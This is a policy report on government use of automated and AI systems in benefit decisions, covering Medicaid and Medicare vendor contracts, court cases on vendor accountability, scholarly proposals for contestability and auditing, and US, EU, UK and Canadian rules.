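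The evidence does not show how often Bridges is wrong. The lawyer's organisation gets two or three calls a month about refusals from Noon's program. Enrolment in the category that includes disabled people fell by 10% over about four years. The state attributes part of the fall to the end of pandemic rules and to people moving to other coverage.

### Coding the new work requirements

A 2025 federal law requires many adults on Medicaid to prove that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, starting by 2027 in most states. States have had to change their software quickly, and they mostly depend on the companies that already run it.

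KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* reports estimates totaling at least $45.6 million for system changes in five states. In March 2025, the consulting firm Accenture estimated that the changes for Iowa's own planned work requirement would cost up to $7 million. By July, its estimate for the federal requirement and other new Medicaid rules was about $20.3 million. The federal government pays 90% of the cost of developing these systems and 75% of the cost of running them. If all of Iowa's changes qualified for the 90% rate, the state would pay about $2 million, which gives it less reason to bargain hard.

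In January 2026, federal officials announced that 10 companies, including Deloitte, Accenture and Optum, had agreed to offer states free or discounted services. The government expected savings of $600 million through 2028, Healthcare Dive reported. But a discount may apply only to a product that a state cannot easily use. Optum's discount covered a module that Vermont rejected because the state would have had to move to a new system.

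The deals also affect how the rule works. Several companies offered to link Medicaid and food stamp records, which could spare many people who have already met the food stamp work requirement from proving it again. Someone still has to decide whether the software should ask for proof, search elsewhere or start ending coverage when no record exists. States were building their systems before the federal government had clarified key details of the law, so developers may have had to settle such questions first.

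In October 2025, four senators asked the contractors whether any contract tied payment to removing people from Medicaid, and whether companies paid a penalty for ending someone's coverage by mistake. Without such a penalty, the patient and the state bear most of the cost of a mistake.

### Paying companies a share of what Medicare saves

Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people, is piloting the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Since January 2026, private companies in the pilot have used AI and other technology to review requests for certain treatments in six states. A doctor can ask for approval in advance (prior authorisation) or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

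Companies in Medicare's WISeR model earn a share of the spending they avert, whereas the contractors that normally process Medicare claims are paid for the cost of their reviews. *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explains how the payment is calculated for prior authorisation. CMS starts with the average regional cost of the treatment, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. The company earns this amount only if it refuses the request and nobody overturns the refusal.

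Suppose the formula pays the company $500 for each refused treatment, and one in five wrongful refusals is later overturned. A wrongful refusal then earns the company an average of $400 (0.8 × $500), before its costs and any penalty, while an approval earns it nothing. Appeals reduce the incentive to refuse but don't remove it unless almost every wrongly refused patient wins one.

CMS has other safeguards. A clinician must review every refusal, and the company must follow Medicare's existing coverage rules. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company pays for each review but gets at most one payment for that patient and treatment. CMS also audits decisions and can cut a company's payments for inaccuracy or end its participation. How well these measures work depends largely on whether the audits catch wrongful refusals that nobody appeals.

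Early supervision found serious problems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March for records about the program. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first 1,000 pages as evidence of widespread delays and denials, and of reports of harm to patients. A second release included letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. According to Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, 459 cases at Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the required three. Zyter, the Arizona contractor, had sent no decision letters, and CMS questioned the pattern of denials at Virtix Health, the Washington contractor.

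Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, while Zyter blamed technical problems and a rushed start. The letters do not show that anyone lost necessary care. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, some procedures that had taken about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

CMS announced WISeR in a notice that its parent department called guidance. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, concluded that the notice was a rule and that the department should have submitted it to Congress. One reason was that the new procedure could affect whether a claim succeeds, even though the coverage criteria stay the same. This supports Mulligan and Bamberger's central argument, because choosing who reviews claims and how to pay those reviewers can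 change people's rights.

In July the Senate voted along party lines against ending the WISeR pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Can people reach the vendor in court?

Houston's school district used teacher scores from the software company SAS in decisions about bonuses and dismissals. SAS estimated each teacher's contribution from pupils' test results. The company kept its code secret, and the district did not check the scores itself. The district told teachers that correcting one score would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's score.

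In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. He thought the vendor, SAS, could keep its trade secrets, but that if secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the district should stop using the scores for employment decisions. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers primarily because of their scores. The ruling came before trial and does not bind other courts, but it gives agencies a good reason to negotiate for disclosure before they buy.

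Getting money from a vendor is harder. The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, the Michigan unemployment case, sued the software companies as well as state officials. The Constitution generally restricts only government, so they had to argue that the companies had acted for the state. The settlement left open whether a vendor is liable when its software violates due process.

Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz argued in *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019) that courts should hold vendors to the Constitution when their systems directly influence government decisions. Otherwise, an agency can say it does not understand the system, while the company says the Constitution does not apply to it. They relied on three existing tests: whether a company performs a traditional public function, whether the government compelled its conduct, and whether the two acted jointly.

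The Supreme Court reads these tests narrowly. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), it held that a private body performs a public function only if government has traditionally and exclusively done that work, and that a government contract alone does not make a private body a state actor. But in *West v. Atkins* (1988), it held that a doctor hired by a state to treat prisoners was a state actor. A company whose staff refuse Medicare claims seems closer to that doctor than a company that sells a general database does. A vendor like Deloitte, which builds and operates a system to a state's specifications, is a harder case.

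Consumer protection law may offer a way around this question, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for unfair or deceptive practices without first deciding whether it acted for the state. In the *Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024), the advocacy groups NHeLP, EPIC and Upturn asked the commission to investigate Deloitte's Medicaid system in Texas. They alleged that Deloitte had overstated the system's accuracy, and pointed out that applicants cannot choose another provider.

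### What the government can write into a contract

The White House budget office's memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025, tells federal agencies how to buy AI and addresses several of the problems the cities described. Agencies should avoid dependence on one vendor by securing rights to their data and the ability to move it elsewhere. Contracts must bar companies from training commercial AI on non-public government data without the agency's consent, and should require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Contracts for high-impact uses must also let the agency meet the safeguards in a companion memo, M-25-21.

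The memo does not cover purchases by states, so it does not apply to Bridges, even though federal money pays most of the cost of such systems. It may not cover WISeR either, since GAO describes the companies' pay as a substitute for the usual purchasing approach. Someone harmed by a badly drafted contract generally cannot sue to enforce a White House memo.

Contract terms can also limit what government does. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation.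 People who welcome such limits may still object to setting them in private negotiations, because the public cannot take part and a later contract can remove the limits.

### Is the contract the main place of control?

There is a good case for focusing on purchasing, because an agency can still walk away before it signs, and a company that wants the sale has a reason to answer questions. In Johnson and colleagues' study, cities often did not renegotiate after signing, and some employees regretted the terms only after the system had caused harm. Scholars and policymakers widely regard purchasing as a powerful way to govern public AI. But the legal scholar Giulia Cusenza, in an abstract published by the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), observes that few have asked whether the contracts deliver what people expect of them.

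The interviews suggest that better contract terms would miss much of the AI cities use, because it often arrives without a negotiated contract. A small city also has little power over a large software company. Several employees thought the law should make some basic duties, such as disclosing how a company will use residents' data, a condition of selling to anyone, so that each city would not have to bargain for them.

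Vendors did not cause all of the failures. Australian officials chose to average people's incomes, and the Dutch government and courts created the rule that made parents repay a whole year's benefit. Even a perfect software contract would not have changed either policy. In Florida, a court order got the Medicaid letters fixed long before the state had planned to fix them.

Contracts matter most for things an agency cannot easily get later, such as access to the code and test results, the right to change the system at a reasonable price, and training for its own staff. But the agency needs employees who can use those rights. Contracts can also remove incentives to refuse people, such as those created by Indiana's speed targets and WISeR's payments.

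## What legal protections have scholars proposed?

A contract binds only the agency and the company that sign it, and a claimant usually can't enforce it. Legal scholars have therefore proposed imposing legal duties on agencies directly. Some of these duties would help an individual dispute a particular decision, while others would require the agency to look for errors even when no one complains.

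### Repairing the notice, the hearing and the code

Citron proposed a remedy for each failure she had found in systems like Colorado's. To make reasons available, she would require every system to keep an audit trail showing the facts and the rule behind each small step, and who entered each fact. The agency would write its notices from that record. She wanted the audit trail to be mandatory because a contractor might otherwise omit it to save money. An audit trail would have helped in Florida, where the mainframe deleted the calculation that families needed to see.

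One proposal to counter automation bias is for agencies to train hearing officers to recognise it and require them to explain in writing which of the computer's findings they relied on. Citron cited research in which trained people examined software's suggestions more closely, but Green's later review found that the bias persists after training. Written explanations may work better, although an officer who simply trusts the computer can still write a plausible one.

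Citron also wanted agencies to publish their source code and test it. Independent policy experts would invent cases, including unusual ones, and work out the right answer to each. The agency would run these cases through the software before launch, during implementation and whenever policy changed. It might keep the cases secret so that a vendor could not design the software just to pass. A review board would let the public comment on the design. Denver already had a welfare policy board whose members included recipients. Federal officials could extend these remedies to state programs such as Medicaid by making open code a condition of funding and requiring states to test systems before accepting them.

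Agencies could not seek public comment on every line of code, so Citron separated mistakes from new rules. When a programmer gets the law wrong, as with Colorado's limits on cancer patients, the agency should simply fix the code. But code that adds something the law does not contain, such as the question about being a "beggar", is arguably a new rule, and the agency should open it to comment.

The main limitation is that Citron was writing about software that applies coded rules, which a person can read. A machine-learning model contains no such rules, so reading its source code reveals little about why it scored one family higher than another. An audit trail can still record the data that went into the score, which would reveal a wrong income figure but not whether the model weighed income badly.

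### A right to contest

By 2021, American proposals for regulating AI mostly relied on checking systems in advance. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued for adding an individual right to contest an AI decision, modelled on due process. This right would also cover decisions outside government, such as those on loans and university admissions.

Kaminski and Urban compare possible versions of a right to challenge automated decisions in two ways. The law can set detailed steps, such as giving an agency 14 days to answer a challenge, or a general standard, such as requiring a fair review. It can also guarantee only a procedure or give people substantive rights as well. Someone losing Medicaid already has a constitutional right to a hearing, so a new right could add more for people whom software merely flags, such as a family selected for investigation.

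The right is meant for people who cannot get anyone to reconsider a decision, but it may help others too. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover a systemic error and save money in the long run. These benefits depend on how the agency responds. Australia's welfare department, for example, kept averaging incomes despite losing many such challenges.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives a reason to allow challenges even when software is accurate. People are more willing to accept authority when it gives reasons they can follow and offers an impartial review. If a system cannot explain each result, Abiri would accept substitutes such as published principles and short, plain letters about important decisions. Published principles alone may not be enough, since Florida's public income table was of little use to families who did not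 know which figures the state had applied to them.

The best objection to an individual right is that the person harmed has to do the work. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several kinds of group rights to contest AI systems. Members of a group can share the cost of an expert, but someone still has to organise the group.

### Keeping some cases for people

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose prospective benchmarking, which would require an agency that automates decisions to collect evidence about its software by having officials decide a random set of cases by hand. Because these cases are chosen at random, they should be similar to the automated ones, so a large difference in results would suggest that the software treats people differently than officials do. Agencies, courts and the public could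 see this difference without understanding the code.

Benchmarking is meant to catch errors that no one has noticed. If Arkansas had let nurses keep deciding care for a random group of people, it could have seen right away how much the algorithm was cutting care. Benchmarking also keeps some staff in practice at deciding cases, and an agency will need them if it ever has to switch off the software.

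Officials are not a reliable standard for judging software. They can differ from one another as widely as the disability judges did, so a gap between officials and software does not show which is right. The comparison also misses mistakes that both make. If Australia had told its officials to average incomes by hand, they would have produced the same false debts as the software.

### Should the agency automate at all?

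Legislatures are usually said to give agencies power because agencies have expertise that legislators lack and can adapt as conditions change. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argue that an agency gives up both advantages when it relies on software its staff do not understand. The Arkansas algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems", and officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. Calo and Citron consider relying on such software worse than hiring a private contractor, who can at least use judgment and give reasons. They add that if software makes the decisions, the legislature could buy it directly rather than delegate to an agency.

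They would keep agencies, which they think turned to automation largely because legislatures underfunded them. But they argue that an agency should adopt a tool if and only if it strengthens the agency's claim to be better placed than the legislature to govern. A model that forecasts the effects of a policy could pass this test, because building it takes expertise and officials still make the decision. A translation tool might also pass if it spared people a long wait for a court interpreter. Software that cuts home care to save money, and that no one can explain, would fail.

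Calo and Citron concede that the line between good and bad uses is hard to draw, and that automating dull tasks can free staff to help people individually. Someone outside the agency also needs to apply the test, since officials who have just bought a system are unlikely to decide that it undermines their own authority.

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that expertise does not make power legitimate. A company may know more about fraud than any official, but that does not entitle it to decide whom to investigate. They find democratic authorisation a more promising basis for legitimacy, and think that in many cases abolishing a system will be better than trying to legitimate it.

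Citron's earlier article gives more practical guidance on which decisions to leave to people. Citron argued that agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion, as when a statute says that an official "may" do something or lets people plead circumstances that no programmer could anticipate. Citron also suggested not automating informal policies that had never gone through public rulemaking. Software is a better choice where consistency matters more than discretion, as when an agency compares a person's income with a limit.

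When officials make a decision, their prejudices can also affect it. Citron proposes using software to support the decision without making it. The software would list the factors to consider and prompt the official to enter how much weight each received. This would make bias easier to find later, though it wouldn't prevent it.

### Rules that adjust themselves

Most of these proposals deal with a decision about one person. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, in *Algorithmic Regulation* (2018), described a broader practice in which an organisation continually collects data, uses it to manage risk or change people's behaviour, and adjusts the system as results come in. Yeung divided this practice into three stages, each of which can take two forms:

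- the system applies a fixed standard or one that adapts;
- it monitors what people have done or predicts what they will do;
- it acts automatically or makes a recommendation to a person.

These three binary choices give eight kinds of algorithmic regulation. Robodebt applied a fixed formula to past earnings and raised debts automatically. The adaptive Dutch childcare model predicted which applications were likely to be wrong and referred them to an official.

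Due process applies mainly at the last stage, when a person is about to lose something. Yeung draws attention to the earlier stages. If a system's standard adapts, two people with the same facts may get different results a month apart, although no official decided to change the rule. A hearing about either case might never reveal the change. But Yeung's account classifies systems and does not provide a remedy. Several of the worst failures, including Robodebt, also came from simple systems with fixed standards.

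### A file and an audit for each model

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a way to deal with standards that shift. US courts review a federal agency's action using its administrative record, the documents that show what the agency considered and why. Caputo would add a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system that the agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. Among other things, the dossier would record:

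- what the system decides, and whether human reviewers ever use their power to reject its answers;
- where its data came from;
- its error rates, overall and for different groups;
- the results of deliberate attempts to make it fail;
- how the agency will notice if it becomes less accurate;
- every change to the system, and who is responsible for it;
- anything the vendor refuses to disclose.

A system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need a much fuller dossier than a system that sorts mail. A claimant could challenge a decision by showing that the dossier was inadequate, for example because the agency knew of a fault and did nothing.

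The agency would have further duties if an update substantially changed results, the reasons for them or the treatment of particular groups. It would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects. For example, if a disability system switched from relying on work history to relying on medical evidence, the same number of people might win their claims, but they would need to send in different documents. Caputo argues that if an update changes the standard itself, the agency has in effect amended its rule and must follow the usual procedure for doing so.

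Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", judges would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had kept a proper dossier and an independent auditor had confirmed that it met set standards. Judges would not assess the technology themselves. The auditors could come from the agency, its inspector general or GAO, and a central office would examine the systems with the greatest impact. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw that the audit had missed.

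But few people who have lost a benefit can afford an expert to find that flaw. If the auditor did not test the software on a group it always gets wrong, such as people with irregular pay, the presumption would make the error harder to challenge. Caputo's proposal also builds on federal administrative law, so it would not cover Tennessee's or Florida's Medicaid system unless the states adopted something similar.

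### Moving correction out of the courts

Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, a concept paper published by Georgetown in May, go further. They think the law relies too much on judges and individual appeals, which make people find the government's errors one at a time. They would require agencies to look for errors continuously:

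1. The agency reports every month how often it approves benefits for different groups.
2. Human experts decide a share of cases without seeing the software's answers, with extra attention to groups for whom algorithms often make mistakes.
3. The agency considers most appeals together, so that patterns show up.
4. When it finds a fault, it reprocesses every affected case, reverses the wrongful refusals, and sends people an apology and an explanation.

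Applicants could also talk to trained staff who would guide them through the process. These staff could report a troubling case but not change the decision. The agency's leaders would have to go through its automated processes themselves.

The plan targets the last step of contestability, in which the agency corrects an error for everyone it affected, but it is slow. A man who has lost his home care needs it back this week and may not be able to wait while the agency collects similar appeals, and the person he reaches by telephone cannot restore it. Cohen and colleagues accept that the Constitution requires some role for appeals, but a workable version of the plan would also need a fast route for urgent cases.

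An agency may also prefer not to find its errors, as Robodebt showed. The paper therefore proposes two new offices. A government information commission would publish clear accounts of what agencies do, so the public would rely less on freedom of information requests. An Office of Government Integrity would inspect how agencies use technology and data. To prevent abuse, its staff could not see citizens' personal data or change anything in another agency's systems, and a permanent log would record everything they did. The office could warn the White House, Congress and the public about a harmful system but could not stop an agency from using it.

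The integrity office is supposed to be independent, but a Supreme Court ruling eight weeks after the paper appeared made that harder to achieve. Caputo explains that *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, overruled the precedent that had let Congress limit the president's power to fire the heads of expert agencies. A president could therefore probably remove the head of an integrity office that criticised the administration. Cohen and colleagues considered putting oversight under Congress but thought Congress might be too weak a check. They also argue that the law should change where it conflicts with their proposals, but Congress cannot overturn a constitutional ruling by statute.

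### Which proposal would catch a wrongful cut?

Suppose a state pays for home care for 50,000 people and checks everyone's eligibility once a year. By law, one-off payments do not count as income, but a vendor's update makes the software treat them as monthly income. Over the next year, 500 people wrongly lose their care. One is a woman whose insurer paid her $1,200 for water damage. The letter ending her care says only that her income is too high.

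| Proposal | Would it catch the error? | Who would benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Citron's test cases | Yes, if one includes a one-off payment and the state tests the update | All 500, who never lose their care |
| Citron's audit trail and detailed notice | Yes, if she sees that the state counted $1,200 a month | People who spot the mistake and appeal |
| Kaminski and Urban's right to contest | Only if she suspects a mistake | People who contest the decision and win |
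| Engstrom and Ho's reserved cases | Probably, if the state compares individual cases | No one, until the state acts on the result |
| Caputo's change trigger | Only if someone notices that the update changed results | Potentially all 500, if the state finds the fault before release |
| Cohen and colleagues' pooled appeals and automatic correction | Yes, once similar cases reveal a pattern | All 500, though some wait months |

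The state could easily miss this fault by only comparing officials' decisions on the reserved cases with the software's decisions on the rest. If the state keeps 1,000 cases for officials, about ten of them will involve a one-off payment. Suppose officials end benefits for 5% of people and the software ends them for 6%. With only 1,000 reserved cases, a gap that small could be due to chance. But if the state also runs the software on those 1,000 cases without acting on the results, it will see about ten disagreements with the same cause.

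Caputo's trigger has a similar problem, because a rise from 5% to 6% may be too small to count as a material change, and the vendor may not know that its update affected anyone. But the woman's lawyer could see in the dossier's log that the software had changed shortly before her benefits ended. Citron's tests might also come too late, because once a system is in use she would require them when policy changes, and here only the software changed. A state adopting her idea should therefore test every software update.

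Calo and Citron's test would not help the woman, because checking incomes against a limit is a suitable job for software. Detailed notices look like the most worthwhile protection. They would also let people catch a caseworker's typing error, which no test of the software would find. But the woman may be too ill to read the notice closely, and automatic correction would protect her even if she never appealed.

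### Does more procedure slow down aid?

Every safeguard takes time and money. Cohen and colleagues warn that extra steps can delay help to people who need it and further advantage those who already have lawyers and experts. In Caputo's example from air quality regulation, changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

Caputo replies that an agency can reuse an audit across many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems. He accepts that if costs rise just as fast, the dossier will only add paperwork and his proposal will have failed. The cost per decision also depends on the size of the program. A $2 million audit costs $20 per decision in a program that decides 100,000 cases, but $1,000 per decision in one that decides 2,000. Small programs would have to share audits or use simpler software.

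The objection is strongest when a safeguard delays the correction of an error. Restoring care to 500 people is also a substantial change in results, so Caputo's trigger might require the state to announce and explain the repair first. Citron's distinction between mistakes and new rules suggests that agencies could fix clear mistakes at once and give notice afterwards.

Test cases and blind checks by experts do not make claimants wait, and clearer letters do not require them to do anything more. Public comment and review boards are more likely to favour those with more resources, because a software company can send a lawyer to every meeting, while a claimant may lose a day's pay by attending one.

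## Which protections are in force, and do they work?

Governments have adopted some of the safeguards that scholars proposed, but many of these rules bind officials without giving claimants anything to enforce. If a rule tells an agency to notify people that it used AI, officials owe that duty to their superiors. A claimant has a right only if she can take a breach to a court, tribunal or regulator that can act on it. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) found that North Carolina's rules require state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but disclaim any enforceable right.

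### What US agencies must do

The main federal rules are in memo M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Under the memo, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things such as a person's civil rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must presume AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding who gets or keeps federal benefits, detecting fraud or imposing penalties. An official can rebut the presumption in writing.

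Before and during its use of high-impact AI, an agency must:

- test the system;
- assess its likely effects and have someone who did not develop it review the assessment;
- monitor it for harm;
- train the staff who act on its output;
- provide suitable human oversight;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

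An agency can meet the appeal requirement by adapting a process it already has, so a disability claimant who could always ask for a hearing may gain nothing. The 2024 memo that M-25-21 replaced also required notice and a way to opt out, but Gaikwad and colleagues point out that the new memo dropped both. A claimant who doesn't know that AI played a part in her case has little reason to question the AI's role at the hearing.

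The memo's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would therefore not cover Robodebt's averaging formula or Florida's Medicaid mainframe, even if a federal agency ran them.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the White House budget office (OMB) within 30 days and recertify it every year. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, agencies had to publish a summary of each waiver by 3 April 2026. An agency that keeps a system secret must still publish how many requirements it has waived.

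### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had until the same day to adopt the minimum practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had complied and had paused or ended any use that did not. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance answers for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact system, and the State Department's inventory gave no information about appeals for its two high-impact systems. Five departments, including Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, had posted no update.

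The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

Agencies write these inventories themselves. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) linked entries for the same systems from 2023 to 2025, using files OMB had posted by April 2026. Agencies reported having established operator training for fewer than one in five deployed high-impact uses. They left a system's potential impacts out of 102 entries, although 94 of these came from Veterans Affairs, which later completed most of its answers.

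The inventories also don't show whether appeals work. On OMB's form, agencies report whether an appeal process exists, but not how many people have used it or won. One Homeland Security tool, Hurricane Score, helped staff decide how strictly to supervise people in immigration cases. Its 2024 entry described a way to contest the outcome, but its 2025 entry listed appeals as precluded by law. The department retired the tool in July 2026 without having explained the change in the inventory.

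Claimants cannot sue under M-25-21, so anyone who wants to overturn a federal decision has to rely on other law, as the foreign students did when they sued over their terminated records.

### How a system leaves the high-impact category

An agency can also avoid the minimum practices by reclassifying a system. Das and colleagues traced 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024. By 2025, agencies had moved 44 of them, about one in six, out of the high-impact category. The inventory required no explanation for 28 of these, and 18 entries gave none. The Justice Department had to justify 32 of its classifications and used the same sentence for all of them. The department's Office of Justice Programs classed PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, as high-impact, but its Bureau of Prisons did not.

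Some reclassifications are probably right. The Department of Energy removed two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory from the category, and a general office assistant might never be the basis for a decision about anyone. But unless agencies give specific reasons, the public can't tell a corrected label from an attempt to avoid the safeguards.

Whether the safeguards apply depends largely on what agencies count as "a principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of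 the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that AI could greatly affect who gets hired by summarizing and recommending candidates, and still not be subject to the safeguards.

OPM's reasoning holds if officials form their own view. The Polish job counsellors rarely changed the computer's answer, which shows why an agency should have to prove that its officials do. But an agency that assumes independent review no longer has to do the testing, training and monitoring that might show whether the review is independent. Staff cuts make the assumption less safe. In October an Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of the cuts, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026).

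Homeland Security's chief AI officer can also waive any requirement of the department's AI directive that took effect in September, including its ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance (FedScoop, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, 2026). Waivers must comply with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's conditions should still protect the minimum practices. The department's additional bans have less protection. Critics note that the officer can lift them without telling Congress or the public, and that waivers have no expiry date.

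A claimant who finds out that AI was involved may still have trouble getting the evidence. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, AI output can become a federal record if an agency relies on it in a decision. But agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the next version. These records could include an AI draft that shaped the final letter.

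### Article 22 and the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 covers simple coded rules as well as machine learning, so it applies to systems that M-25-21 leaves out.

The right has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Under the first two, people can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Under the third, which matters most for government, their protection depends on the safeguards in the specific law. Dutch law, for example, lets public bodies automate decisions that do not involve profiling, which is why software can still award child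 benefit.

An organization that only supplies a score can still be covered by Article 22. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a public body that sends fraud scores to a benefits office. It is less clear that being selected for an investigation, as opposed to losing a benefit, is a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply.

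In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. Idaho's Medicaid participants, who were told only that the budget formula was a trade secret, had to sue to get such a review.

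Neither ruling awarded anyone the loan or the phone contract, because both cases were about access to information. A third case, about Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud, was also limited to access to information. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied, and ordered the company to explain the decisions. Data protection regulators have had some success against public agencies. The Dutch authority fined the tax administration over the childcare benefits scandal, and Sweden's benefits agency withdrew its fraud model during an investigation. Those results stopped or punished unlawful processing, but a parent who had lost money still needed a separate decision to get it back.

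### The AI Act's duties have not started

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers of these systems must manage risks, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. An agency that uses such a system must assign competent staff to oversee it, assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use, and tell people that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them.

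The Act also provides a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Unlike Article 22, this right covers decisions in which an official takes part, so it would help a claimant whose caseworker had signed whatever the software recommended.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for benefits systems were due to apply from August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Systems already in use may have longer, since the Act's 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make them comply.

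Both supporters and opponents of stricter regulation have criticized the delay. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that lawmakers postponed the problem instead of fixing it. Because of the delay, claimants can't yet rely on these duties to challenge a decision.

### Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain inherited Article 22 from EU law and relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have had more freedom to make significant decisions by software alone, though stricter conditions apply if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. People can enforce these rights through the data protection regulator or the courts. The rights apply only if there was no "meaningful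 human involvement" in the decision, so a claimant may first have to argue that an official's involvement was not meaningful.

Britain's public register of algorithms is a weaker protection. Government policy, not statute, requires central departments to publish records describing certain algorithmic tools. In January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. A claimant might learn from the register that a tool exists, but she can't use an entry to reopen her case.

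Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, is closer to what Citron proposed. It covers federal systems that assist or replace an official's judgment, including those that follow coded rules. A department must assess a system's impact on a scale from I to IV and publish the result. It must also give notice, explain its decisions and tell people how to challenge them. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. But the directive is an executive policy that the government can amend, and a proposed AI statute lapsed in January 2025. An internal review warned in 2021 that the directive was too narrow (Reevely, 2021, *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'*).

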